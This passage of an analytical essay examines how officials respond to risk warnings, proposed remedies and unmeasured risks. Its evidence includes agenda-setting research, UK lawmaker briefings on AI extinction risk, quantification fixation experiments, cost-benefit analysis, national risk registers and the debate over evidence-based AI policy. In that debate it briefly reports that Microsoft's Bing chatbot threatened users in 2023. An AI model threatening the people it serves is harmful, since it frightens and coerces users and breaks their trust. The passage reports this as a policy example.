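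It is less clear what Campbell and Kay's experiment implies about leaving the remedy out, because every participant in this comparison read about a policy. The market policy may have raised the share of Republicans persuaded to 55 per cent, the carbon tax may have lowered it to 22 per cent, or both may have happened. The participants were also members of the public answering straight after reading. A minister with scientific advisers might find it harder to dismiss a forecast, although she would have more to lose by accepting it.

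### Problems that arrive with a proposal

The evidence on how officials respond comes mostly from interviews and case histories. The most influential account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the late 1970s, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health or transport, and asked what they were focused on and why.

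Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem when a statistic changes, a disaster happens or a programme goes wrong. Meanwhile, specialists draft proposals and spend years getting colleagues used to them, often with no particular crisis in mind. The political mood shifts independently, for instance after an election. Major change becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short period of opportunity, which he called a policy window.

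A proposal can exist long before a suitable problem comes up. Kingdon describes how supporters of urban mass transit presented it first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and later to the energy shortage.

He also distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects that officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A problem can reach the governmental agenda without a proposal, but it is much more likely to reach the decision agenda if a workable proposal is attached. Officials who find no such proposal tend to move on to something else.

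Kingdon's account supports a weaker claim than premise 2. Officials do notice problems that come without remedies, but they seldom reach a decision on them. The account also gives little support to the idea that the same author must supply both the estimate and the remedy. In most of Kingdon's examples, different people supplied the two, and an advocate combined them when an opportunity arose.

Relying on existing proposals may work less well for existential risks. Health and transport had large communities of specialists who had already written proposals. For a danger that few people study, there may be no proposals ready when an opportunity to act arises, and the people who made the estimate may be the only ones able to write one in time.

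The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979) that a difficulty counts as a problem only if something can be done about it. Everyone dies eventually, for example, but no government department treats this as a problem to solve. This is a plausible description of how officials talk, but it is circular as a rule for choosing which dangers to study, because people often discover that something can be done only after they have treated a difficulty as a problem for some years.

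Officials don't always follow Wildavsky's rule. In 2022, Congress asked for a list of catastrophic threats and didn't limit the request to threats that somebody knew how to reduce.

### Why governments disregard warnings of war

Scholars of diplomacy have studied a similar question for decades, because governments have often had warning of wars or massacres they failed to prevent. Alexander George and Jane Holl examined the gap between warning and response in a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, and argued that better forecasts alone would not close it. Warnings are usually ambiguous, and officials remember earlier false alarms. An official who takes a warning seriously also has to decide what to do about it. If all her options are unpopular or have other serious drawbacks, she has a motive to conclude that the warning is weak.

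This resembles solution aversion, except that the warning doesn't have to state the unwelcome remedy. An experienced official can work out for herself that a warning of genocide implies sending troops. Omitting the remedy may therefore do little to stop her from dismissing the warning, since she will assume the remedy she fears most. In that case, the author might do better to propose a milder remedy that she hadn't thought of.

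In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of the person who gives it as well as the official who receives it. They disagree with accounts that mainly blame the official. They argue that whether a warning persuades depends largely on the kind of conflict, the political situation at the time, and how well the official knows and trusts the source. On this view, a remedy is only one of several things a persuasive warning needs.

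Officials may not act on a warning even when it comes with a remedy. In January 1994, three months before the genocide in Rwanda began, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled headquarters in New York about an informant who believed that a militia was preparing to exterminate Tutsi. The informant thought his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons within 36 hours. His superiors had a rough estimate of the danger and a specific plan, but they told him not to go ahead because they thought it exceeded his mandate.

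Cases like this can't show how often officials ignore warnings. Historians look for warnings after a disaster, when the accurate ones are easy to pick out from all the others that officials were reading at the time. If officials heeded a warning, there may be no disaster for historians to study.

### What UK parliamentarians did when a campaign asked them to sign

The most detailed recent account of briefing lawmakers on an existential risk is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), from the campaign group Control AI. It describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

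At these meetings the campaign specifically asked lawmakers to support a public statement that acknowledged the concern that AI could cause human extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. One in three did, although people had told the campaign at the outset that no lawmaker would ever back such strong wording.

The one-in-three figure doesn't show that the request persuaded lawmakers, because every lawmaker counted received one and there is no group to compare them with. García Martínez stresses that the request was clear, but the lawmakers also heard about the Nobel laureates and company heads who had warned of extinction, saw polls in which most of the British public supported regulation, and often left with press articles, any of which might have persuaded them. They had also agreed to a meeting, which makes them more receptive than average, and the figures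 are the campaign's own. Signing a statement is also much easier than passing a law.

A better comparison would also need a different measure of success. Lawmakers can't sign a statement that nobody has shown them, so a group that wasn't asked to sign one would automatically score zero. Researchers could instead use Hansard, the official record of debates, to count how often each lawmaker later raised the subject in Parliament.

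García Martínez's account only partly supports a remark sometimes made by people who brief officials, that officials ask what you propose and seldom ask whether the problem is real. If an advocate opens by claiming that AI poses an extinction risk, she expects the reply to be "How so?" She answers by listing distinguished people who share the concern, not by proposing a remedy. Some lawmakers doubted that the problem was real, suspecting that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. One also doubted it, confident that a company's board would stop the company from building anything too dangerous.

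Around 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most had used it for little more than simple tasks, so it makes sense that they would first consider whether to believe the claim. The remark may be truer of officials who have already settled that question. García Martínez also posted her account on LessWrong (leticiagarcia, 2025), where a commenter called Orpheus16, who had briefed congressional staff in Washington, described meeting more and more policymakers who understood the problem at least a little but were confused about what solutions it needed.

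That comment supports premise 1 and counts against premise 2. A policymaker who asks what the solutions are has started looking for a remedy instead of ignoring the problem. What happens next presumably depends on whether anyone can answer her. Control AI could answer because it already had proposals for an independent regulator and for licences to train the largest models.

Other lawmakers, whom García Martínez calls defeatist, reacted more as the fear-appeal theory would predict. They pointed out that governments hadn't even managed to remove harmful videos from the internet, and asked how anyone could expect to control something as powerful as advanced AI. They seem to have accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could control it, so a remedy section would have helped them only if it gave them reason to think the remedy could work.

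Lack of time was another obstacle. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom dealt mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none. Unlike an official with a large department, a lawmaker with three overworked assistants often can't ask somebody to find a remedy. Premise 2 is probably closest to the truth for people in that position.

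### What a direct test would involve

None of this evidence comes from a study that gave officials the same estimate with and without a remedy. The medical experiment compared a treatable disease with an untreatable one, and nearly everybody in the fear-appeal studies received advice. Neither studied officials. The research on agendas and on warnings does concern officials, but the researchers didn't control what those officials read.

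Researchers could directly test how a proposed remedy affects officials' responses by randomly assigning them to different versions of a paper, all with the same risk estimate. One group would get the estimate alone, a second would also get a remedy they were likely to accept, and a third would get one they were likely to dislike, to check for solution aversion. A fourth would read that no remedy was known, since saying nothing about a remedy may affect people differently from saying there isn't one. The researchers could then compare how many in each group asked for more information, assigned the matter to staff or raised it in public.

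The main obstacle to testing this is finding enough officials. Suppose one in three would respond to the paper with a remedy and one in five to the paper without one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need about 170 officials in each group. Four groups would require about 680 people, which is more than the 650 members of the House of Commons. Local government would be more practical, because there are thousands of councils and researchers have already tracked which US cities adopt the results of trials.

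## Why unmeasured risks tend to go unacted on

Officials who want to act still have to choose which dangers to deal with. According to premise 3, a risk without an estimate loses out to risks that have one. That could happen when a person compares two options, an agency adds up the benefits of a regulation, a government lists national risks, or lawmakers decide how much proof to ask for. But perhaps officials neither measure nor reduce the risks they don't care about, in which case an estimate would change little.

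### Numbers against words

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants and coin the term "quantification fixation" for the effect they found. In each experiment, people chose between two options that were each better in a different respect. The researchers tried to give everyone the same information, but randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or a partly filled bar.

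In one experiment, people chose between a $400-a-night hotel with a rating of 5 and a $100-a-night hotel with a rating of 3. The more expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6 per cent of people when ratings were shown as numbers and prices as rows of cash symbols, compared with 33.0 per cent when prices were shown as numbers and ratings as rows of stars.

Participants might have misread the symbols, so Chang and colleagues supplied a key in another experiment, in which people chose a site for a conference. In the key, "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. Even so, 78.0 per cent chose the better-connected site when connectedness was the numeric attribute, compared with 60.8 per cent when sustainability was. People also didn't seem to treat a number as a sign that an attribute mattered more. In a follow-up about restaurants, 72.4 per cent rated cost as more important than travel time when cost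 was shown as a number, and 76.4 per cent did when travel time was.

Chang and colleagues think people favour numeric attributes mainly because numbers are easy to compare. They tested this by asking 2,000 people to imagine voting on part of a city's budget. The choice was between two parks, one scoring higher for benefit to the community and the other for efficiency, with only one of these attributes shown in numbers. When the numeric scores were 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1 per cent chose the more beneficial park if benefit was the numeric attribute, compared with 75.0 per cent if efficiency was. Other participants saw the same scores as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92. The corresponding shares were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent, so the advantage of being numeric reversed slightly.

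A figure may therefore make people more likely to act on a risk only if they can easily compare it with other figures. The superforecasters' estimate of annual extinction risk, 0.00016 per cent, is probably hard to compare, like 23/92 and unlike 25/100, although Chang and colleagues didn't test very small probabilities. But the number needn't be precise, since people still favoured the numeric attribute when the researchers gave a restaurant's price as a range from $25 to $45.

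These experiments show that people underweight what they see only in words or pictures, not that they ignore it, so they support a weaker claim than premise 3. A third of participants still chose the more expensive hotel when its better rating was shown only as a row of stars. But the researchers always described the non-numeric attribute in some way, and people would presumably give even less weight to a danger that nobody has described.

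The comparison also differs slightly from the one in premise 3, where both hotels had a numeric price or both had a numeric rating. An official comparing a flood with an AI accident has an estimate only for the flood, and none of the main experiments tested a comparison in which only one option had a number.

In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, people chose which employee to promote based on prospects of advancement and likelihood of staying. When both attributes were given as numbers, about 28 per cent chose the employee with better prospects of advancement. When neither was, 33 per cent did, a difference that could be chance. The share rose to 44 per cent when only advancement was numeric and fell to 22 per cent when only the likelihood of staying was. So a ranking of risks entirely in words might be no more biased than one entirely in numbers. The problem arises when a ranking mixes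 words and numbers, as rankings usually do because some risks are much easier to estimate than others.

None of the participants were chosen because they were officials. Officials might be more careful, but there is reason to expect a stronger bias in those who work with budgets every day. They are probably comfortable with numbers, and participants who said they were comfortable with numbers showed the bias more strongly. Participants' actual mathematical ability made no detectable difference.

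The closest real case to these experiments is a regulation whose cost is stated in dollars but whose benefit is only described in words. If officials behave like the participants, they will lean towards the cheaper option, which is usually to do nothing.

### Benefits that drop out of the total

In cost-benefit analysis, an agency estimates the costs and benefits of a rule in money and compares the totals. President Reagan ordered most US agencies to do this for major rules in 1981, and later presidents kept the requirement with some changes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that an agency can go ahead with a rule only if it shows that the benefits justify the costs, or if the law requires the rule.

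The executive order lets agencies consider values that are hard or impossible to quantify, such as fairness and human dignity. But Sunstein adds that cost-benefit analysis is difficult and perhaps impossible when officials can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities, as is the case with many existential risks.

Some analysts have counted a missing figure as zero. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, describe a study by the economist Robert Hahn, who collected 136 regulations and gave dozens of them a benefit of zero because the agencies hadn't put a value on it. One of the regulations was a 1995 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on waste incinerators. The rule covered seven pollutants, but the EPA had enough data to value cuts in only three. Hahn left the other four (dioxin, cadmium, mercury and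 lead) out of the total, although everyone agreed that they were poisonous.

Hahn gave a reasonable defence of counting unmeasured benefits as zero. He argued that any other figure would be arbitrary and that a zero encourages agencies to find the real one. The legal scholar Richard Parker replied that the benefits were plainly not zero. Masur and Posner agree with Parker on this point and add that the encouragement is useless if the agency can't get the data. They would let agency staff make an informed guess, provided the staff later check and revise it.

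Missing figures also mattered in a 2015 Supreme Court case. The EPA had limited mercury from power plants at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion. It valued the benefit of lower mercury emissions at about $5 million, counting only harm avoided in children whose mothers ate contaminated fish during pregnancy. The agency described many other effects, including memory loss, poorer heart health and harm to wildlife, but gave them no dollar value. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, said it wasn't rational to impose billions in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits".

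Masur and Posner call the missing figures fatal to the regulation, which is probably too strong. The Court ruled against the EPA because it had ignored cost when it first decided to regulate. The agency had also estimated benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year from removing other pollutants with the same equipment, but the Court set these aside because the agency hadn't relied on them in that decision. Still, the comparison that Scalia found absurd would have looked quite different if it had included mercury's other effects.

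These cases suggest that a missing estimate hurts a rule, but Masur and Posner's own data are less clear. They found that of the 106 major rules US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013, the agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two and gave no figure for the benefits of 47. For example, the Department of Agriculture changed school lunches at a cost of about $3.2 billion without estimating how much healthier the children would be. The Department of Justice required prisons to spend an estimated $468.5 million a year on preventing rape without estimating how many rapes this would prevent.

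Agencies quite often act on harms whose reduction they haven't measured, and they continued to do so after 2013. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 11 of 30 major rules reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year did not quantify either costs or benefits. Farber (2022), in *Unquantified Benefits*, mentions a regulation for which the EPA had no figures for some of the risks and relied instead on Congress's policy of protecting the most vulnerable people.

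Masur and Posner even suspect that leaving benefits unquantified can help an agency. An agency that publishes a low estimate of the benefits has to explain why it is going ahead anyway, and may have to defend the rule in court. Companies may also respond to any published estimate with one of their own. The agency avoids both problems if it says that the benefits are impossible to quantify. In most of the cases they studied, Masur and Posner think agencies could have put at least a partial value on the effects.

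Their results fit this suspicion. In 44 of the 48 rules with partial figures for both benefits and costs, the benefits the agency had counted already exceeded the costs. Agencies may be publishing numbers only when they support a rule. But the same result would appear if agencies mostly dropped rules whose numbers looked bad.

The larger problem with using this dataset to test premise 3 is that it contains only rules that agencies issued. If an agency gave up on a rule because it couldn't put a figure on the benefits, the rule isn't there. A count of rules also can't show whether an agency would have chosen a stricter rule if it had those figures. Masur and Posner give the example of the Obama administration's plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants, which the EPA expected to bring net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion by 2030. The plan easily passed cost-benefit analysis without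 figures for damage to plants and animals or for some of the health effects. With those figures, the EPA might have been able to justify a stronger plan, so their absence may have limited how much the agency did.

The legal scholar Richard Revesz pointed out in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014) that economists have managed to put figures on several benefits that agencies once thought unquantifiable. Some risks, then, are unmeasured only because nobody has done the work yet. But as Farber notes, every extra analysis takes staff time and money away from other regulations, and delaying a rule that would do a lot of good is itself harmful.

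### What governments leave off their lists

Many governments keep an official list of the main risks to the country, which planners use to decide what to prepare for. These lists test premise 3 more directly than regulations do, because the people who compile them have to decide openly what to include.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a longer internal assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 95 risks, including a pandemic, a national power cut and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Officials estimate how likely each accident or natural hazard is in the next five years, and how likely each deliberate attack is in the next two. For each risk they use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly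 unlikely extremes.

These rules make officials less likely to act on the risk of rare catastrophes, even when someone has measured it. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has about a one-in-two-hundred chance of happening within five years, but nearly a one-in-ten chance within a century. The worst version of a pandemic or a war, the one that might threaten humanity, is the kind of extreme that officials remove first.

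The internal assessment has had stricter limits. According to a description of its method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk has a two-year horizon, and there should generally be evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that it will occur in the next year. The description has no clear date, but the horizon is now five years, which suggests that officials have since changed at least part of the method.

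The experts' annual extinction estimate from earlier, about 1 in 26,000, is above that floor, but the superforecasters' estimate, 1 in 625,000, is below it. Even at the lower probability, extinction would cause about 110 expected deaths a year in the UK alone, since it would kill the whole population of about 69 million. An equally unlikely landslide that would kill 1,000 people would cause about one expected death every 625 years. An official using a floor based only on probability would set both risks aside for the same reason.

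This is bad for extinction risk, but it doesn't support premise 3. Officials can't apply a probability floor to a risk without some idea of its probability, so an estimate of 1 in 625,000 might give them a reason to leave the risk out.

Another rule in the same document supports premise 3 almost word for word. Officials could exclude a risk because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". They would then place it under review and come back to it later, but planners who worked only from the finished list would not see it.

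Officials made an exception for deliberate attacks. These could go on the list without meeting the numerical threshold if there was credible evidence that somebody intended and was able to carry out the attack, and that the country was vulnerable to it. The government could evidently do without a probability when it took a type of danger seriously enough to design a different test for it.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson examined five national risk assessments for a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Each appeared to include few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks. Norway's assessment had one sentence on how a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, and nothing on how this would affect the rest of the world.

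Boyd and Wilson also ranked six hypothetical risks by expected deaths under different assumptions. They varied the period from one year to fifty, the discount rate from 0 to 3 per cent, and whether they used a challenging scenario or the worst case. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. They point out that readers of a risk register seldom know which assumptions its compilers made, or whether the public would agree with those assumptions.

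Boyd and Wilson's argument doesn't depend on a long horizon. They estimate that several existential risks have higher expected deaths than the risks usually on a national list, even if we count only people alive today and look only one year ahead. Other researchers consider the probabilities behind these estimates far too uncertain to use, but Boyd and Wilson make the good point that governments already accept very uncertain figures for more familiar hazards. Switzerland put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. In *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, the Center for Security Studies in Zurich compared nine European countries and found noteworthy differences in their estimates for pandemics, volcanic eruptions and other hazards that should affect them in similar ways.

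Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why a risk is left off the list, because solar storms are uncertain too and they are included. Familiarity may matter more. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) criticises a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on local natural disasters and leaving out nuclear war and other global catastrophes. It also notes that the United Nations' new hazard profiles include asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions but not nuclear war. On most estimates, an asteroid impact is much less likely than a nuclear war, but it is easier to calculate and far less awkward for governments to discuss. Nuclear war could therefore have been left out either because it is hard to measure or because it is politically sensitive.

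Governments can choose longer horizons. The European Commission recommends that countries look at least 25 to 35 years ahead and include any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6 per cent of national income. In 2022 the US Congress ordered a 30-year assessment, for which RAND examined six dangers, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and AI. The UK's main risk register covers sudden events likely in the next two to five years, the minister Dan Jarvis said in 2025 when an MP asked how it took account of climate tipping points (Parallel Parliament). The UK now deals with slow-moving problems, such as climate change and the effects of AI, in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had asked for that analysis to include extreme risks and to look 15 to 25 years ahead.

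It is uncertain how much it matters if a risk is left off a register. Boyd and Wilson mention that even the local authorities who are supposed to use risk registers are often unaware of them. The UK government also keeps stockpiles and emergency teams for consequences that many disasters share. These give some protection against unlisted risks, though they work better for a power cut than for a nuclear winter.

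### How much proof to ask for

The demand for evidence can disadvantage an unmeasured risk before anyone writes a list or a regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this is happening with AI. The paper responds to several people who wanted stronger evidence before governments regulated the technology, including Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and said that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

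Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. For instance, researchers can easily check whether a chatbot will insult a group of people, and companies have become good at preventing it. The subtler associations that the same chatbot makes between groups and traits are harder to detect, and they have persisted. Effects on society as a whole are harder still to study in a laboratory. If lawmakers act only on strong evidence, they will deal with the first kind of problem and tend to neglect the others, even if the others are worse.

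Risks without a precedent have the same disadvantage. The space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be 39 per cent.

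Casper and colleagues also argue that companies won't produce the missing evidence unless someone makes them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. They quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an opposing lawyer could later show it to a jury. A company that follows such advice will have fewer records of danger, so anyone who later asks for evidence will find less of it.

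Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning a product, while process rules limit how they do it, for example by making them register a system with the government. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because the government would learn more through them. They list 15 such measures, nine of which only require developers to document something, such as their own risk assessments or how they would shut a system down. None of the 15 requires anyone to know in advance which risk is most serious.

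Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors make the best-known case on the other side in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make major commitments to address it. They ask researchers to list the ways AI could do harm and to measure the marginal risk of each, meaning how much AI adds to what people could already do without it. They also want a list of possible policies, and then a plan that matches each policy to the conditions in which it would be appropriate.

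There are good reasons for this approach. If a chatbot gives a terrorist nothing that he couldn't find in a library, a law against the chatbot does little good, however frightening terrorism is. Laws are also hard to repeal, so it can be better to wait for information that would change the choice. The plan for matching policies to conditions would also give officials something to do as soon as the evidence came in, which is what people who want remedies in risk papers are asking for.

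Casper and colleagues call these goals easy to agree with and too vague to be useful. They ask, for example, why an existing database of AI risks doesn't already count as the first list. If nobody says what would be enough, opponents of regulation can always ask for more, and Casper and colleagues show that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests did this for years. They also complain that five of the article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. That is a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

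One weakness of the historical comparison is that we remember tobacco and climate change because the dangers turned out to be real. To learn how often demanding more evidence is a mistake, we would also need the much less famous cases where people demanded evidence of a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting, monitoring, and government study of transparency requirements. Their high standard applies to policies that commit governments heavily, which a duty to file a report arguably does not. The remaining question is whether governments should require developers to report now or study the idea further. Casper and colleagues think a reporting duty would be a light burden because the leading developers have already promised to do much of what it would require. Critics worry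 that the reports would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports gave people a reason for stricter rules.

California has since moved in their direction. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. He had rejected an earlier bill partly for lack of evidence, but he was willing to sign one that would produce some. Premise 3 seems weaker when the proposed action is itself a way of measuring the risk.

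### Whether neglect comes first

Risks may go unmeasured because people aren't acting on them, although so far we have mostly assumed the reverse. Measurement costs money, and people tend to spend it on measuring things they already worry about.

Suppose officials care about 50 out of 100 risks. They measure 80 per cent of the risks they care about and 20 per cent of the rest. They act on 60 per cent of those they care about and 10 per cent of the rest, whether or not the risks have been measured. They then act on 25 of the 50 measured risks and only 10 of the 50 unmeasured ones. Measured risks therefore get action two and a half times as often, even though measuring them had no effect on the decisions.

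The US began regulating fine particles in the air before much of the research measuring their harm was done. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* recounts that the EPA set its first standards for these particles in 1997. The EPA and other federal bodies have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars researching how the particles affect health. The government had some evidence when it set the standards, but the decision to regulate made better estimates worth the money. By 2024 the EPA could state that a stricter standard would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

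Officials can also stop producing an estimate they used to produce. In January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It cited uncertainty and said its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the change came with a new rule weakening pollution limits for some power-plant turbines, and that an EPA spokeswoman said the agency was still considering health benefits.

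The economists at Resources for the Future reject the EPA's reasoning. They point out that the agency had published ranges and other measures of uncertainty for decades. They also note that it still counts the costs to industry in dollars, with only six lines on how uncertain those costs are. They expect the missing figures to lead to weaker regulation.

They may be right, and Chang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to think so, because the agency's analysts now have costs in numbers and benefits in words. But the agency weakened the turbine rule in the same month that it left out the figures. If its leaders wanted less regulation anyway, they could have removed the figures to make that easier to defend, and restoring them wouldn't necessarily bring back the old rule. Opponents of a weak rule would still find the figures useful, for instance in court.

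Several of the earlier examples also fit the idea that neglect comes before the lack of measurement. Masur and Posner think agencies could have estimated many of the benefits they left blank. A company that tells its engineers not to write about defects has chosen not to know about them. Congress asked for estimates of catastrophic risk because some of its members were already worried.

Chang and colleagues' work is the strongest evidence that numbers themselves affect decisions, because they assigned the numbers at random, so participants' concerns couldn't have determined who saw them. The effect was often 10 to 20 percentage points in a choice between two fairly similar options. An effect of that size could easily decide which of two floods an official prepares for, but it is less likely to make her act on a danger that she thinks is absurd or that belongs to another department.

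The two explanations can reinforce each other. If officials ignore a risk, nobody pays to measure it, and when someone proposes to act, an opponent can say there is no evidence. An outside researcher can interrupt this cycle with an estimate the government didn't ask for, which is roughly what people who write risk papers hope to do. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on an encouraging precedent. Early researchers on the ozone hole and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to look for it.

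Researchers could learn more by studying risks that became measurable for reasons unrelated to official concern, for example because scientists built an instrument for some other purpose. If officials then did more about those risks than about similar unmeasured ones, measurement would probably be the reason.

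## Whether a doubtful number is better than none

If officials neglect risks that nobody has measured, the author of a risk paper has a reason to supply a figure even when she has little evidence for it. Because of quantification fixation, the figure might get attention whether or not it is reliable.

### How researchers estimate existential risks

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and informally rated ten methods that researchers use or could use. Their criteria included rigour and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could apply the method.

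| Method | Main weakness | Rigour | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract argument, for example from our likely position in human history | Ignores evidence about particular dangers | Very low | High |
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | People read the same record differently | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Handle linked failures badly | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which connect events by conditional probabilities | Depend on starting assumptions when evidence is thin | Medium to high | Low |
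| Adapted scientific models, such as climate models | Modellers rarely designed them for extreme outcomes | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Overconfidence, and reasoning that often goes unstated | Low to medium | High |
| Surveys of experts | Experts may share a bias | Medium | Medium |
| Surveys weighted by past accuracy | Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions | Low to medium | Low |
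| Structured discussion among experts | Slow, with pressure to agree | Medium to high | Low |
| Prediction markets | Can't pay out after an extinction | Medium | Medium |

Estimates of a risk can differ enormously even when the model is very simple. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza would start a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. Both estimates combined the chance that a worker gets infected with the chance that biosecurity then fails, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

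About 45 per cent of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had already complained that no estimate of the risk of human extinction had been made using a rigorous and suitable method.

Experts' opinions of a risk can be too low as well as too high. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then asked them to imagine what such a disease would be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, but the experts were still unwilling to be quoted because they feared for their reputations.

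In a 2020 reply, summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum points out that most of the studies in the review don't estimate the probability of existential catastrophe. An estimate for nuclear war, for example, needs both the chance of a war and the chance that it would be severe enough to destroy civilisation, and most of the studies stopped before the second step. Baum also notes that better methods are generally harder to use, so a small team in a hurry will tend to produce a poor number.

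Baum thinks a number arguably matters only if it affects a decision, which is close to the concept of the value of information. Beard, Rowe and Fox see more need for numbers, because somebody has to decide which risks to work on first and because some technologies reduce one danger while increasing another.

### How an assumption became an estimate

In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern had to decide how much weight to give people in the distant future. He didn't think they mattered less because they would live later, but he accepted that they might never exist. To allow for this, he assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. He chose that figure because his model required one and wasn't trying to measure the risk.

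Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said that Stern's review had "suggested" this chance of extinction. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, describes how a full-page quotation in the report called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if the estimate was correct, an extinction event was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. He writes that *The Atlantic* then centred an article on this comparison.

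Other writers then repeated the figure but attributed it to different sources. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, posted on Slashdot by HughPickens.com, credited it to the Global Challenges Foundation, which published the report, and described it as the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* credited it to "scientists". The Big Picture's *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (2016) objected that the comparison mixed up different periods of time, but that objection would apply even to a well-founded figure.

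A critic on Tumblr eventually pointed out that Stern had only assumed the number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published a correction with a link to the critique, and *The Atlantic* corrected its article. In its correction note, the magazine gave the figure as .01, ten times too high.

The figure could gain authority without anybody lying about it. It came from a well-known government review, and the comparison with car crashes made it easy to repeat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warned elsewhere in their report that nobody can estimate annual extinction risk robustly, but readers of the quotation didn't see the warning. Sandman gives a similar example from 2004, when an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran assumptions about a flu pandemic through a computer model. The media reported the output, 2 to 7.4 million deaths, as the agency's prediction.

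Corrections don't fully undo this. In their review, first published four years after the correction, Beard, Rowe and Fox still counted Stern's figure as one person's judgement of the probability of extinction, although they noted what he had used it for.

Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century also changed when it was repeated. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, cited it as the chance of human extinction in a speech published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is a wider category.

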